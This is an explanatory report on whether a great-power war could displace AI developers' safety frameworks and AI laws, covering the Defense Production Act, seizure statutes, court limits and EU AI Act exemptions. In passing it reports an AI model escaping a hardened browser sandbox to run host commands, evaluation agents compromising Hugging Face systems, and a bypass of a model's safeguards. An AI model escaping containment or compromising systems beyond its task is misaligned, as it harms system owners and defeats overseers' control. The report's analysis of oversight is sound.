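# Would war override AI developers' safety commitments and domestic AI rules?

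## The commitments and rules at stake, and four ways war could set them aside

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies for handling dangerous abilities in those models, and several governments have passed laws on AI. The people who drafted them had peacetime in mind, when companies compete with one another, regulators have time to investigate, and no enemy's progress in AI might decide a war. A war between the United States and China would change all of these conditions. Whether the policies and laws would still bind anyone is an open question, and it is hard to answer partly because different people could set aside different rules for different reasons.

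In the United States, much of the restraint on AI companies is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 the leading companies signed an accord at the White House in which they promised to police themselves. Two months later, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, there were still no new laws and the companies were asking for some. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that the government should be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

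### Safety frameworks and use restrictions

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous abilities in its models to the safeguards it promises before further training or release. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the company has promised a stronger safeguard. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks.

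OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to a model's abilities in three areas (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) that could lead to "severe harm," which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and building working attacks on them without human intervention. At that threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified protections that meet a Critical standard.

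In September 2026 OpenAI declared that a model had crossed this line for the first time. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a test in which the model, Astra, broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. Malicious people might use Astra to attack others, so OpenAI trained it to refuse and at first opened its most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra might also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, so OpenAI added monitoring that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it mid-task.

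The delay was short. OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks that summer after agents in one of its cyber evaluations compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August under new security requirements. OpenAI also decides on its own safeguards. An internal advisory group recommends them, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

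AI developers can rewrite the safety frameworks they set for themselves. Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, and by July it had reached version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Some revisions tighten the policy. One gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to approve outside reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0 made deeper changes, comprehensively rewriting the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was redrafting its own framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been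 hypothetical.

A use restriction, by contrast, is a term in a developer's policy or contract that bars certain uses of a model, whoever the customer is. Anthropic's two best-known restrictions prohibit mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. They brought the company into open conflict with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats that conflict as a fight over whether the company or the state sets the limits on military use.

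The difference between use restrictions and safeguards against loss of control matters a great deal in wartime. If a government forces a developer to drop its ban on autonomous weapons, that may be a grave step, but the developer can still guard the model against theft, test it for dangerous abilities and watch it for unauthorized behavior. If the government instead has the developer train the next model without isolation or monitoring, the result could be a catastrophic accident or a system that its makers cannot control, and the government is exposed to that danger along with everyone else. An army has an obvious reason to want a use restriction removed, but much less reason to want a safeguard against loss of control removed unless it causes delays. Evidence that governments push aside use restrictions is therefore weak evidence that they would push aside these safeguards.

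Safeguards against misuse fall between the two. A military hacking unit would want a model that does not refuse to attack hardened targets, and a developer could switch off those refusals for one trusted customer while leaving the monitoring on. The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency was already using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

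### The laws and their enforcers

Domestic AI laws make parts of these voluntary policies mandatory, and GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the European Union. The EU AI Act is the broadest of the domestic laws. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on the attorney general, with an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois also has a frontier-AI law, and attorneys general ordinarily enforce such state laws. China has no single AI statute. Its internet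 regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, leads enforcement of separate measures, including a duty to register many public-facing generative AI services. These laws do not cover everything the companies have promised. In a document matching its practices to the Californian and European requirements, OpenAI (2026) noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them.

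### Why a great-power war is a different case

A great-power war is open armed conflict between states with the largest military and industrial capacity, such as the United States and China. Regional wars are a poor guide to great-power war. The United States fought for years in Iraq and Afghanistan without converting its civilian industry to war production, and neither enemy threatened to overtake it in advanced technology.

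Great powers at war mobilize industry. Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean saltpeter, an ingredient of explosives, in 1914. Germany faced running out of ammunition within six months and turned to making ammonia by a new chemical process. When German submarines then threatened America's saltpeter supply, President Woodrow Wilson had the government build a hydroelectric dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River. Computing power and electricity could be as important in a war that depends on AI, and a government short of them would have reason to decide which companies get them and for what.

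The enemy may also be a leading AI developer. In peacetime, a company that slows down risks losing customers. Ya Libnan's reprint reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks in 2026, and the company stayed in business. In a war with China, officials might think the same delay would help the other side. Each government would fear the other's progress. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough among the events that could push Washington toward tighter control, and an American lead in dangerous capabilities among those that could push Beijing. It also notes that there is no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, so each government could be reacting to a partly mistaken view of the other.

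Such a war may also be long. A war of a few weeks could end before a legislature amended a law or a developer finished training a new model. Over several years, emergency measures could become routine and new statutes could replace old ones, but courts could also rule against the government and accidents could build support for safeguards. Wartime arrangements can outlast the war. Congress turned down Henry Ford's 1921 bid for the Muscle Shoals works, and the later Tennessee Valley Authority expanded public control over power in the region.

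### Four forms of override

A rule can lose its force without anyone repealing it. "Override" here covers four outcomes:

1. An order displaces the rule. The president, for example, uses the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law for directing private industry, to make a developer supply a model without its use restrictions.
2. An exemption keeps the rule from applying in the first place. The EU AI Act, for example, does not cover systems that a state uses exclusively for military purposes.
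3. The company gives the rule up. A developer, for example, deletes a promised pause from its safety framework because a foreign rival is close behind.
4. The rule stays in force and nobody enforces it. An attorney general, for example, declines to sue a developer that skipped a safety report while filling war orders.

Orders and exemptions usually leave a text that a court or a historian can read, although secrecy may delay that. But if a regulator just chooses not to enforce a rule, there may be no record. In practice the forms also overlap, since the threat of an order can persuade a company to give way before the government issues one. In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, threatened to use the DPA to change Anthropic's terms of service. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the dispute ended instead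 with a supply chain risk designation. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can shut the supplier out of defense work.

### Step by step, all at once, or neither

Much of the argument about what governments would do concerns "nationalization," which people define differently. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships "soft." The Cairo Review focuses less on shares than on who holds the model, who may use it and who decides on its release. A state could control all three without owning any part of the company.

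The Cairo Review makes the fullest case that governments will take control step by step. In its account, Washington starts with visibility, through reporting duties and tests of new models. It then moves to conditional permission, which gives it a say over risky deployments, and later to operational integration, which includes classified development, secure facilities, and government direction of computing capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis intervenes.

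The Cairo Review finds the early steps already under way. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the DPA to make developers share safety-test results. An order of June 2026 rejected licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day channel for giving the government access to models before release. Soon afterward the government had Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. The Review sees the likely result as similar to the defense industry, where companies stay private but the government gets priority during a crisis. For China it predicts "state steering." Even in a war over Taiwan, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, mandatory access and direct instructions to companies, because it can already make a private lab behave like a national asset.

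Others expect governments to take the companies over outright. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that he had been warning other technology executives of this for six months (Fortune, 2026). He based his forecast on domestic politics and did not mention war. The wartime version of the argument is that legal and financial obstacles look large only while officials regard AI as an ordinary industry, and would shrink quickly if officials came to think AI could decide the conflict. Some writers call for a takeover without predicting one. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants AI out of the hands of "oligarchs," while Schneier, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn the two companies into national laboratories if they failed financially.

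The third position is that existing law and the state's own interest will hold back both kinds of control. A direct American takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that would be difficult to settle quickly, according to The Cairo Review. Even the milder step that the Pentagon threatened in February was legally uncertain, and jhallard finds it still unclear how the DPA could have applied. Seizing a lab could also hurt the state, because the lab could fall behind if it lost its best researchers. The Cairo Review gives this as a reason for restraint in Beijing, where the legal barriers are lower.

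People who oppose government control on principle often cite the same costs, but they are not necessarily defending the safety rules. In June 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, warned against government stakes in AI companies (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). When Amodei called for mandatory audits and risk assessments that November, Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture" because it would impose fixed costs that large labs could absorb but startups could not.

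## US powers to order a company to comply

A president needs legal authority to override an AI developer's rules by order. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. Congress passed the law in September 1950, early in the Korean War, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court ruled on whether he could. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the answer depends on the demand, because the DPA gives the government a firm basis for some demands on an AI developer and a doubtful one for others.

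### From finding to penalty

The process starts when the president, or an official acting for him, judges that a contract is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." That standard is easy to meet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), national defense in the Defense Production Act covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, the protection of critical infrastructure and any directly related activity. An AI model for military planning or hacking would easily fit that definition.

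The Congressional Research Service also describes a stricter finding that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. It treats this finding as a condition of every use of Title I, the part of the DPA that holds the compulsory powers. But section 101(b) requires it only when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The government would not need the finding to order one model from one developer, but it probably would to ration AI chips across the economy.

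Officials then place a rated order, which a company must accept and fill ahead of ordinary business. Under Commerce Department regulations, the order carries a rating and a delivery date. A "DX" rating, reserved for the most urgent programs, outranks a "DO" rating. The company normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. It may not charge the government more than it would for a comparable commercial order, or impose different terms.

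A company can refuse an order on only a few grounds, set out in 15 C.F.R. 700.13. It must refuse an order that it cannot fill by the delivery date, and tell the buyer the earliest date it can deliver. It may refuse if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, if it does not supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has not sold any for two years. Rozenshtein notes that the Commerce Department can override these optional grounds. None of the grounds covers a supplier who thinks the product is too dangerous to deliver.

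Willful refusal to comply is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance. The fine would matter little to a large AI company, but its executives might worry about prison. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein cites, expects that a developer with objections would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

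Title I also contains the allocation power, which lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate. The government used it in the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's court of appeals whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that presidents have barely used it since. A wartime government could try to use it to assign data-center capacity to particular developers or projects. Because the president can set conditions, the government could also demand more safety, for example by giving computing power only to developers that isolate their most dangerous models.

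The DPA's information power is much milder. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to collect safety-test results and reports on training activities and model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Republicans called even that overreach, and President Trump rescinded the order. The order still helps the government, since a company can hardly argue now that AI lies outside the DPA altogether. But an official who learned through this power that a model had failed a safety test would need some other authority to make the company deliver the model or hold it back.

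### Three demands on an AI developer

Suppose first that computing capacity runs short and the Pentagon orders a developer only to process military requests before anyone else's. The government's legal case is strong, because officials regularly use the Defense Production Act (DPA) this way, including for software and information-technology services. The company keeps its product and its terms, and customers who have to wait have few legal grounds for complaint. The company could still object to the delivery date, or to an order for more capacity than it has. The main safety risk is indirect, since military requests could leave fewer servers for testing the next model.

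A demand for the same model without contractual limits is a harder case. The Pentagon probably wanted this from Anthropic in February 2026. The government would argue that only the terms of sale change, because the model's weights and abilities stay the same. It could then issue a rated order and, if the company insisted on its regular terms, have the Commerce Department set aside that ground for refusal. It could also use the allocation power and treat removing the limits as one of the conditions the president may set.

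Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are part of the service, that it offers nobody a model without them, and that the government is therefore demanding a new product. Government agencies have claimed that the DPA lets them make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily produce, but Baker thinks Congress would have had to authorize this clearly and did not. Bullock considers neither side's argument "a slam dunk," while Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power tilts the dispute somewhat toward the government. If Anthropic had already given an agency or ally a version without the restrictions, it would find it harder to claim that no such product exists.

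Retraining the model to remove its safeguards is the most extreme of the three demands and the government's weakest legally, because a model with different trained behavior looks like a different product. The government could argue from the DPA's text, which defines services to include the development of a critical technology item. It would also have a stronger case than the FBI did in 2015 and 2016, when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers, and one magistrate judge in New York refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the DPA gives the president an express power to compel. Rozenshtein still expects that courts might balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

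A government that expected to lose this argument could instead ask for the weights and have its own engineers retrain the model, so that the developer's staff would not have to do work they objected to. The developer could reply that it makes the weights only for its own use and sells access to the model. The dispute would then depend again on the regulation's grounds for refusal and the Commerce Department's power to remove those grounds.

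Retraining might remove only the model's refusals, or it might also damage the behavior that lets the developer monitor and stop the model. The government has a better legal case for ordering a company to drop contractual limits, which is also less dangerous because the safeguards against loss of control can stay in place.

### An order for a model that is not ready

A fourth kind of demand would not require the developer to change anything. For example, six months into a hypothetical war with China, a company has trained a model that crosses the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. The framework requires protections that will take another ten weeks to finish. The Pentagon wants the model for operations against Chinese networks and places a DX-rated order for delivery in three weeks.

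The finding is easy to make. The company would then look for grounds to refuse. If only its own staff have used the model, it can plausibly argue that it makes the model solely for internal use and does not supply it. That argument is weaker if the company has opened the model to a few outside testers, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber functions. The company could also argue that it cannot deliver within three weeks. The Pentagon would answer that the model already runs, so the company is able to deliver it but unwilling.

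The company's framework carries little weight at this stage, because a supplier normally cannot avoid a rated order by adopting an internal policy against filling it. Under California's SB 53 the company could at least point to a legal duty to follow the framework, but it would be relying on state law to resist a federal order.

The Commerce Department could direct the company to accept the order. The company would probably deliver under protest and go to court, where it could argue that Congress never authorized officials to compel the supply of an unreleased model. The government would reply that the model exists and the president has found that the war requires it. A judge who had to decide within days might well hesitate to stop the delivery.

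Much would still depend on how the order was written. An order for access through the developer's own servers would leave the company's monitoring in place. The company could also confine the model to an isolated network and deliver the unfinished protections later. An order for the weights by a fixed date would leave far less room for such safeguards. An order to resume training that the company's framework had paused would go further, because the company would have to create a more dangerous model rather than hand over an existing one. That demand would meet many of the same objections as forced retraining.

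The government may not need to issue an order. Baker observed that having the power can be enough to get results through consultation, and Rozenshtein suspects that legal uncertainty may have been the point of Hegseth's threat. A company facing prosecution, the loss of government business and accusations of helping the enemy might revise its framework before any order is issued.

### The liability shield and state safety law

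A company may have to break another rule to obey a DPA order. Section 707 of the DPA protects it from damages and penalties for anything it does, or fails to do, as a direct or indirect result of complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists section 707 among the few provisions with no end date, so the protection remains in force when most of the DPA expires.

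Courts have disagreed about how firm the government's instruction must be. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that section 707's liability shield could cover late aircraft deliveries that resulted from informal government pressure during the Vietnam War. In April 2020, President Trump invoked the DPA to keep meat plants running during the pandemic. Tyson Foods later tried to move lawsuits over workers' deaths into federal court, arguing that it had acted under federal direction. An appeals court rejected that argument in 2021 because Tyson had not shown that federal officials were directing its work as it claimed. The ruling concerned which court should hear the lawsuits and did not settle the scope of section 707, but it suggests that a company should get its orders in writing.

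Section 707 would protect an AI developer best against a fine. If a written order made the company deliver a model before it had completed the steps in its framework, and California's attorney general sought civil penalties, the company could argue that its violation resulted from complying with the order. That defense would be weaker if the company had also failed to publish a safety report that the order did not prevent it from publishing. Section 707 also does not repeal the state law, which would still apply to the company's other models and to every developer without an order.

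The law is less settled on whether a DPA order can go beyond this and displace state law directly. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over state law when a company cannot obey both, so a valid order to deliver by Friday should defeat a state rule that forbids delivery before Monday. Whether Congress or the president can preempt state AI laws in general is a separate issue. The government has already tried to override state law with a DPA order in the oil industry. An executive order gave the Interior and Energy secretaries independent authority over energy under the DPA, according to Mondaq's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act (Trump EO Tracker)*. In March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the DPA to direct Sable Offshore to restore a California pipeline system. The system had been shut since a 2015 spill, and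 state regulators had kept Sable from restarting it. Justice Department lawyers argued that such an order could override the state's requirements.

The pipeline dispute is a close parallel to a federal challenge to a state AI safety law, since the federal government used a production statute against rules meant to prevent accidents. But the government has an easier case with the pipeline, because transporting oil is a pipeline's ordinary function and the DPA's definition of national defense expressly covers energy production. The Justice Department's opinion also binds only officials, not judges.

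### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Congress let the law lapse in October 2025, revived it that November until 30 January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September in the annual defense authorization act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

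The stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September kept the DPA from lapsing again on 30 September (The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the new expiry date at 11 December 2026. A longer renewal depends on the next defense authorization bill. The House version includes a renewal through 2031 (Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). In early December, negotiators were still working on a final text, and party leaders were considering combining it with a funding bill (Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). If Congress does not finish the bill by 3 January 2027, it dies and a new Congress under Democratic control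 starts over (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout*, 2026).

An expired Defense Production Act (DPA) would slow a wartime president only a little. An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the whole Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush turned to older mobilization statutes that have no expiry date. Congress could also revive the DPA in a day.

A House committee approved H.R. 7688, the bill to modernize the DPA, 41 to 0 in April 2026, and in June a congressman proposed adding it to the defense bill (Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The bill would let the president use the Title I priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit would have given Anthropic another argument in February 2026. It would barely help a developer in a war with China, because the president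 can declare a national emergency himself and would certainly do so.

The bill would also give the DPA's committee of officials a subcommittee on emerging technology, covering fields such as AI and semiconductors, and raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. The president could "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed the purchase of critical technologies, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define which regulations are relevant. A president might apply this power to federal rules on buying and testing AI, though the word "regulations" does not naturally describe state statutes such as SB 53.

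H.R. 7688 would also limit one form of soft nationalization. In 2025 the Defense Department used the DPA to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and was set to become its largest shareholder. The bill would bar DPA purchases that left the government with 15% or more of a company's shares. Congress could raise that ceiling, and other statutes might allow purchases that the DPA did not.

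### What the Iran war brought into use

The war with Iran is a recent, though much smaller, test of which powers a government chooses. By June 2026 it had strained American stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles (The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026)). In a memorandum to Hegseth dated 11 June, Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). Those words match section 708 of the DPA, which lets the government bring competing companies together in voluntary agreements and protects them from antitrust suits, but does not force any company to produce anything.

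The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that on 22 October, with fuel prices high, Trump allowed the DPA's financial incentives to be used for oil production, pipelines and storage. He also waived the statutory requirements that normally precede such spending, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). The administration put $150 million into gasoline and diesel production, but experts quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* doubted that it would help soon, because refineries were already at full capacity and new units take months to start.

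In this war the government mostly paid and coordinated, and the Sable order was the conspicuous exception. This is modest evidence that the government uses compulsion as a last resort when companies want the work. Missile makers had no objection in principle to making more missiles. An AI developer that refused to release an unready model would resemble California's regulators more than a missile maker. AI could also face the refiners' problem. If new data centers take too long to build, a government in a hurry has more reason to redirect existing computing power, and the DPA's allocation power is designed for that.

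### Powers that war opens or widens

The DPA no longer lets the government take over a factory. Congress allowed its requisition powers to expire in 1953, but other statutes still permit seizure. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president order goods for the armed forces from any plant, mine or other facility able to produce them, if Congress has authorized the purchase. If the owner refuses, misses the deadline or will not accept a reasonable price, the president can seize the facility and have a government agency run it. Refusal is a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

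A provision in title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, grants a similar power when the country is at war or war is imminent. It applies to products of a type that a company usually makes or is capable of making. This weakens an AI developer's defense that it has never offered the product before.

Both laws date from an industrial age, and a court would have to decide whether access to a model counts as a product or material and whether a data center counts as a plant. The government could reasonably argue that a data center does, because it is a physical facility full of machines. But many developers rent computing capacity from cloud companies, so one firm may own the building while another owns the weights and employs the staff. Seizing the building would not oblige the developer's researchers to keep working.

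Under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a state or threat of war can close wire communication facilities, suspend the rules that govern them, or have the government use or control them in return for compensation. This authority can last until six months after the war or threat ends. The president could use it to give military traffic priority or cut a data center off from the public internet. It would be a weak legal basis for changing how a developer trains or tests a model, because Congress wrote it for the transmission of messages.

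War can also remove a financial reason for caution. Section 707 of the DPA gives a company a defense against lawsuits, but in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a case about the makers of the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that the section does not require the government to repay what a company has spent on settlements. But during a declared national emergency, Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets defense agencies make or amend contracts without following the usual contract laws, and agencies have used it to promise contractors compensation for unusually hazardous risks.

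Before delivering an unready model, a developer worried about lawsuits after an accident could ask the government to promise to cover the cost. The developer would then have one less commercial reason to finish the safeguards. Officials might instead insist on inspecting the model they were insuring, and the law permits either arrangement.

### What courts could stop

The best-known limit on wartime orders comes from the Korean War. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. He said a stoppage would endanger soldiers in the field. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no such power, and the government returned the mills to their owners.

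Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard way to analyze presidential power. A president is strongest when he acts with the authorization of Congress and weakest when he acts against its will. When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, he acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome may depend on events. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had in 1947 considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes, and he had not followed the statutes that did allow seizure.

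The case protects AI developers less than it first appears to. Congress has authorized rated orders for priority access, and seizures that follow section 18 of the Selective Service Act, if a model falls within that section's terms. A retraining order is more open to challenge, because the president would be in the twilight zone if a court read the DPA as silent on new products. If Congress passed H.R. 7688, an order issued outside the emergencies the bill lists would go against Congress's expressed will.

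A long war would give Congress time to close gaps in the president's powers. Congress passed the First War Powers Act within two weeks of Pearl Harbor and the Second, which granted wide powers over allocation and requisition, about three months later. *Youngstown* would not protect a company against a similar new statute, because the ruling limits what the president can do without authorization from Congress.

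The duty to pay compensation limits seizure mainly by making it expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a coal mine the government had seized and run in 1943 to avert a wartime strike. A frontier AI company would be far harder to value than a mine, since much of its worth lies in future products and in staff who could leave. But courts can set the amount years after a seizure, so a government that thought AI might decide the war would probably take the company first and argue about the price later.

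The major questions doctrine gives a developer a better chance of stopping an order. Under it, courts want clear authorization from Congress before they accept that an old or ambiguous statute gives the executive a vast power. The Supreme Court had relied on it shortly before the Anthropic dispute to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein argues that the further a demand goes beyond priority access to existing products, the more the doctrine hurts the government. But the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy in the interest of defense, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security. If other justices shared his view, the argument would be weakest in national security cases, where developers would need it most.

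A developer could also invoke the First Amendment. If its choices about what a model will and will not do are expression, an order to retrain the model would force the developer to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The argument fits refusals and stated values better than technical safeguards. A locked-down server or a monitor that halts an unauthorized hacking attempt is hard to see as the company's speech, and an order to drop the contract's use restrictions would not change what the model says.

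Past decisions offer some evidence of how judges would apply these doctrines in wartime. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho, King and colleagues, 2005) examined more than 3,000 of the Supreme Court's civil rights and liberties decisions, covering about six decades from 1941. It matched cases decided in wartime with peacetime cases that were similar in such respects as the justices' political leaning and the lower court's ruling. In war, the Court became less likely to side with the person claiming a right, by roughly ten percentage points. Surprisingly, the study found this effect in cases unrelated to the war but not in cases about the war itself.

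The authors suggest that in war-related cases the justices give more weight to whether Congress and the president acted together than to the right at stake. That would fit *Youngstown*, and it would mean that a developer's chances depend more on whether Congress backed the order than on whether the country is at war. The result should still not reassure a developer much. The Court decides few cases directly about a war, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The study also covered civil liberties, whereas a challenge to a DPA order would depend largely on how the Court reads an economic statute. Finally, its data include only one great-power war fought with full industrial mobilization. During that war the Court upheld price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), along with a procedure that sharply restricted when and where people could challenge them.

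Even if a developer won in court, the ruling might come too late. The steel companies lost control of their mills for less than two months and got back roughly what they had owned. A developer forced to hand over a model's weights could win just as quickly, but by then the military might already have copied, altered and used them.

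## Exemptions and waivers written into AI rules

A government that wants AI for a war may not have to override any rule, because legislators exempted military work when they wrote the law. Such an exemption applies in peace as well as in war. A waiver lets an official suspend a rule that otherwise applies, usually for a stated reason and period. In either case, the developer may never receive an order it could challenge in court.

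### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces this exemption, Article 2(3), with the drafters' reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the drafters thought international law was a better framework for lethal force. The exemption covers private companies as well as ministries, requires no approval and has no expiry date. An army can therefore deploy an AI targeting system without the risk management and human oversight that the Act will require for software that screens job applicants.

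The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act still covers the system and the company must make it comply, although the army's own use remains exempt. The Act also covers a military system once police use it for ordinary law enforcement. The European Commission describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes, but the legal text also exempts an army's use of an ordinary civilian product.

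The exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems," but the largest developers mostly sell general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model is the trained component and a system is the product built around it. If a developer sells one model to hospitals and to the German army, the army's targeting tool is exempt, but the model is still on the civilian market. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must still assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also send the European Commission their safety framework and a report on the model. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and those duties would continue if a war broke out.

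A developer could avoid most of its obligations under the EU AI Act by separating its military and civilian products. If it trained a model for the armed forces alone, it could cite Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A regulator might reply that selling the model to a ministry puts it on the market, and that the military exemption covers systems, not models. But Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security, and a government at war would rely on that. The Act therefore constrains a model shared by soldiers and civilians much more than it constrains one built for the military alone.

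Governments could also stretch the term "national security." The Act exempts an intelligence service looking for saboteurs but covers a police force doing similar work for public security. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, expects this line to be hard to draw and argues that the exemption contradicts earlier EU case law. In *Privacy International* (2020), for example, the Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when a state made telecom companies pass data to its security agencies. The Court could narrow the AI exemption in the same way, but probably only after years of litigation.

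### A waiver for emergencies, and the treaties behind it

A company must normally complete a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before selling the system. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority allow a system to be used before this assessment is complete. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* lists the grounds, which include "exceptional reasons of public security" and the protection of key infrastructure. An electricity company under wartime cyberattack might therefore qualify.

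The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, and the company must finish the assessment without undue delay. The authority must also tell the Commission and the other member states about the waiver, and they have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the waiver was justified. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can use a system first and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it at once and discard the results. Article 46 does not lift the duties on general-purpose models.

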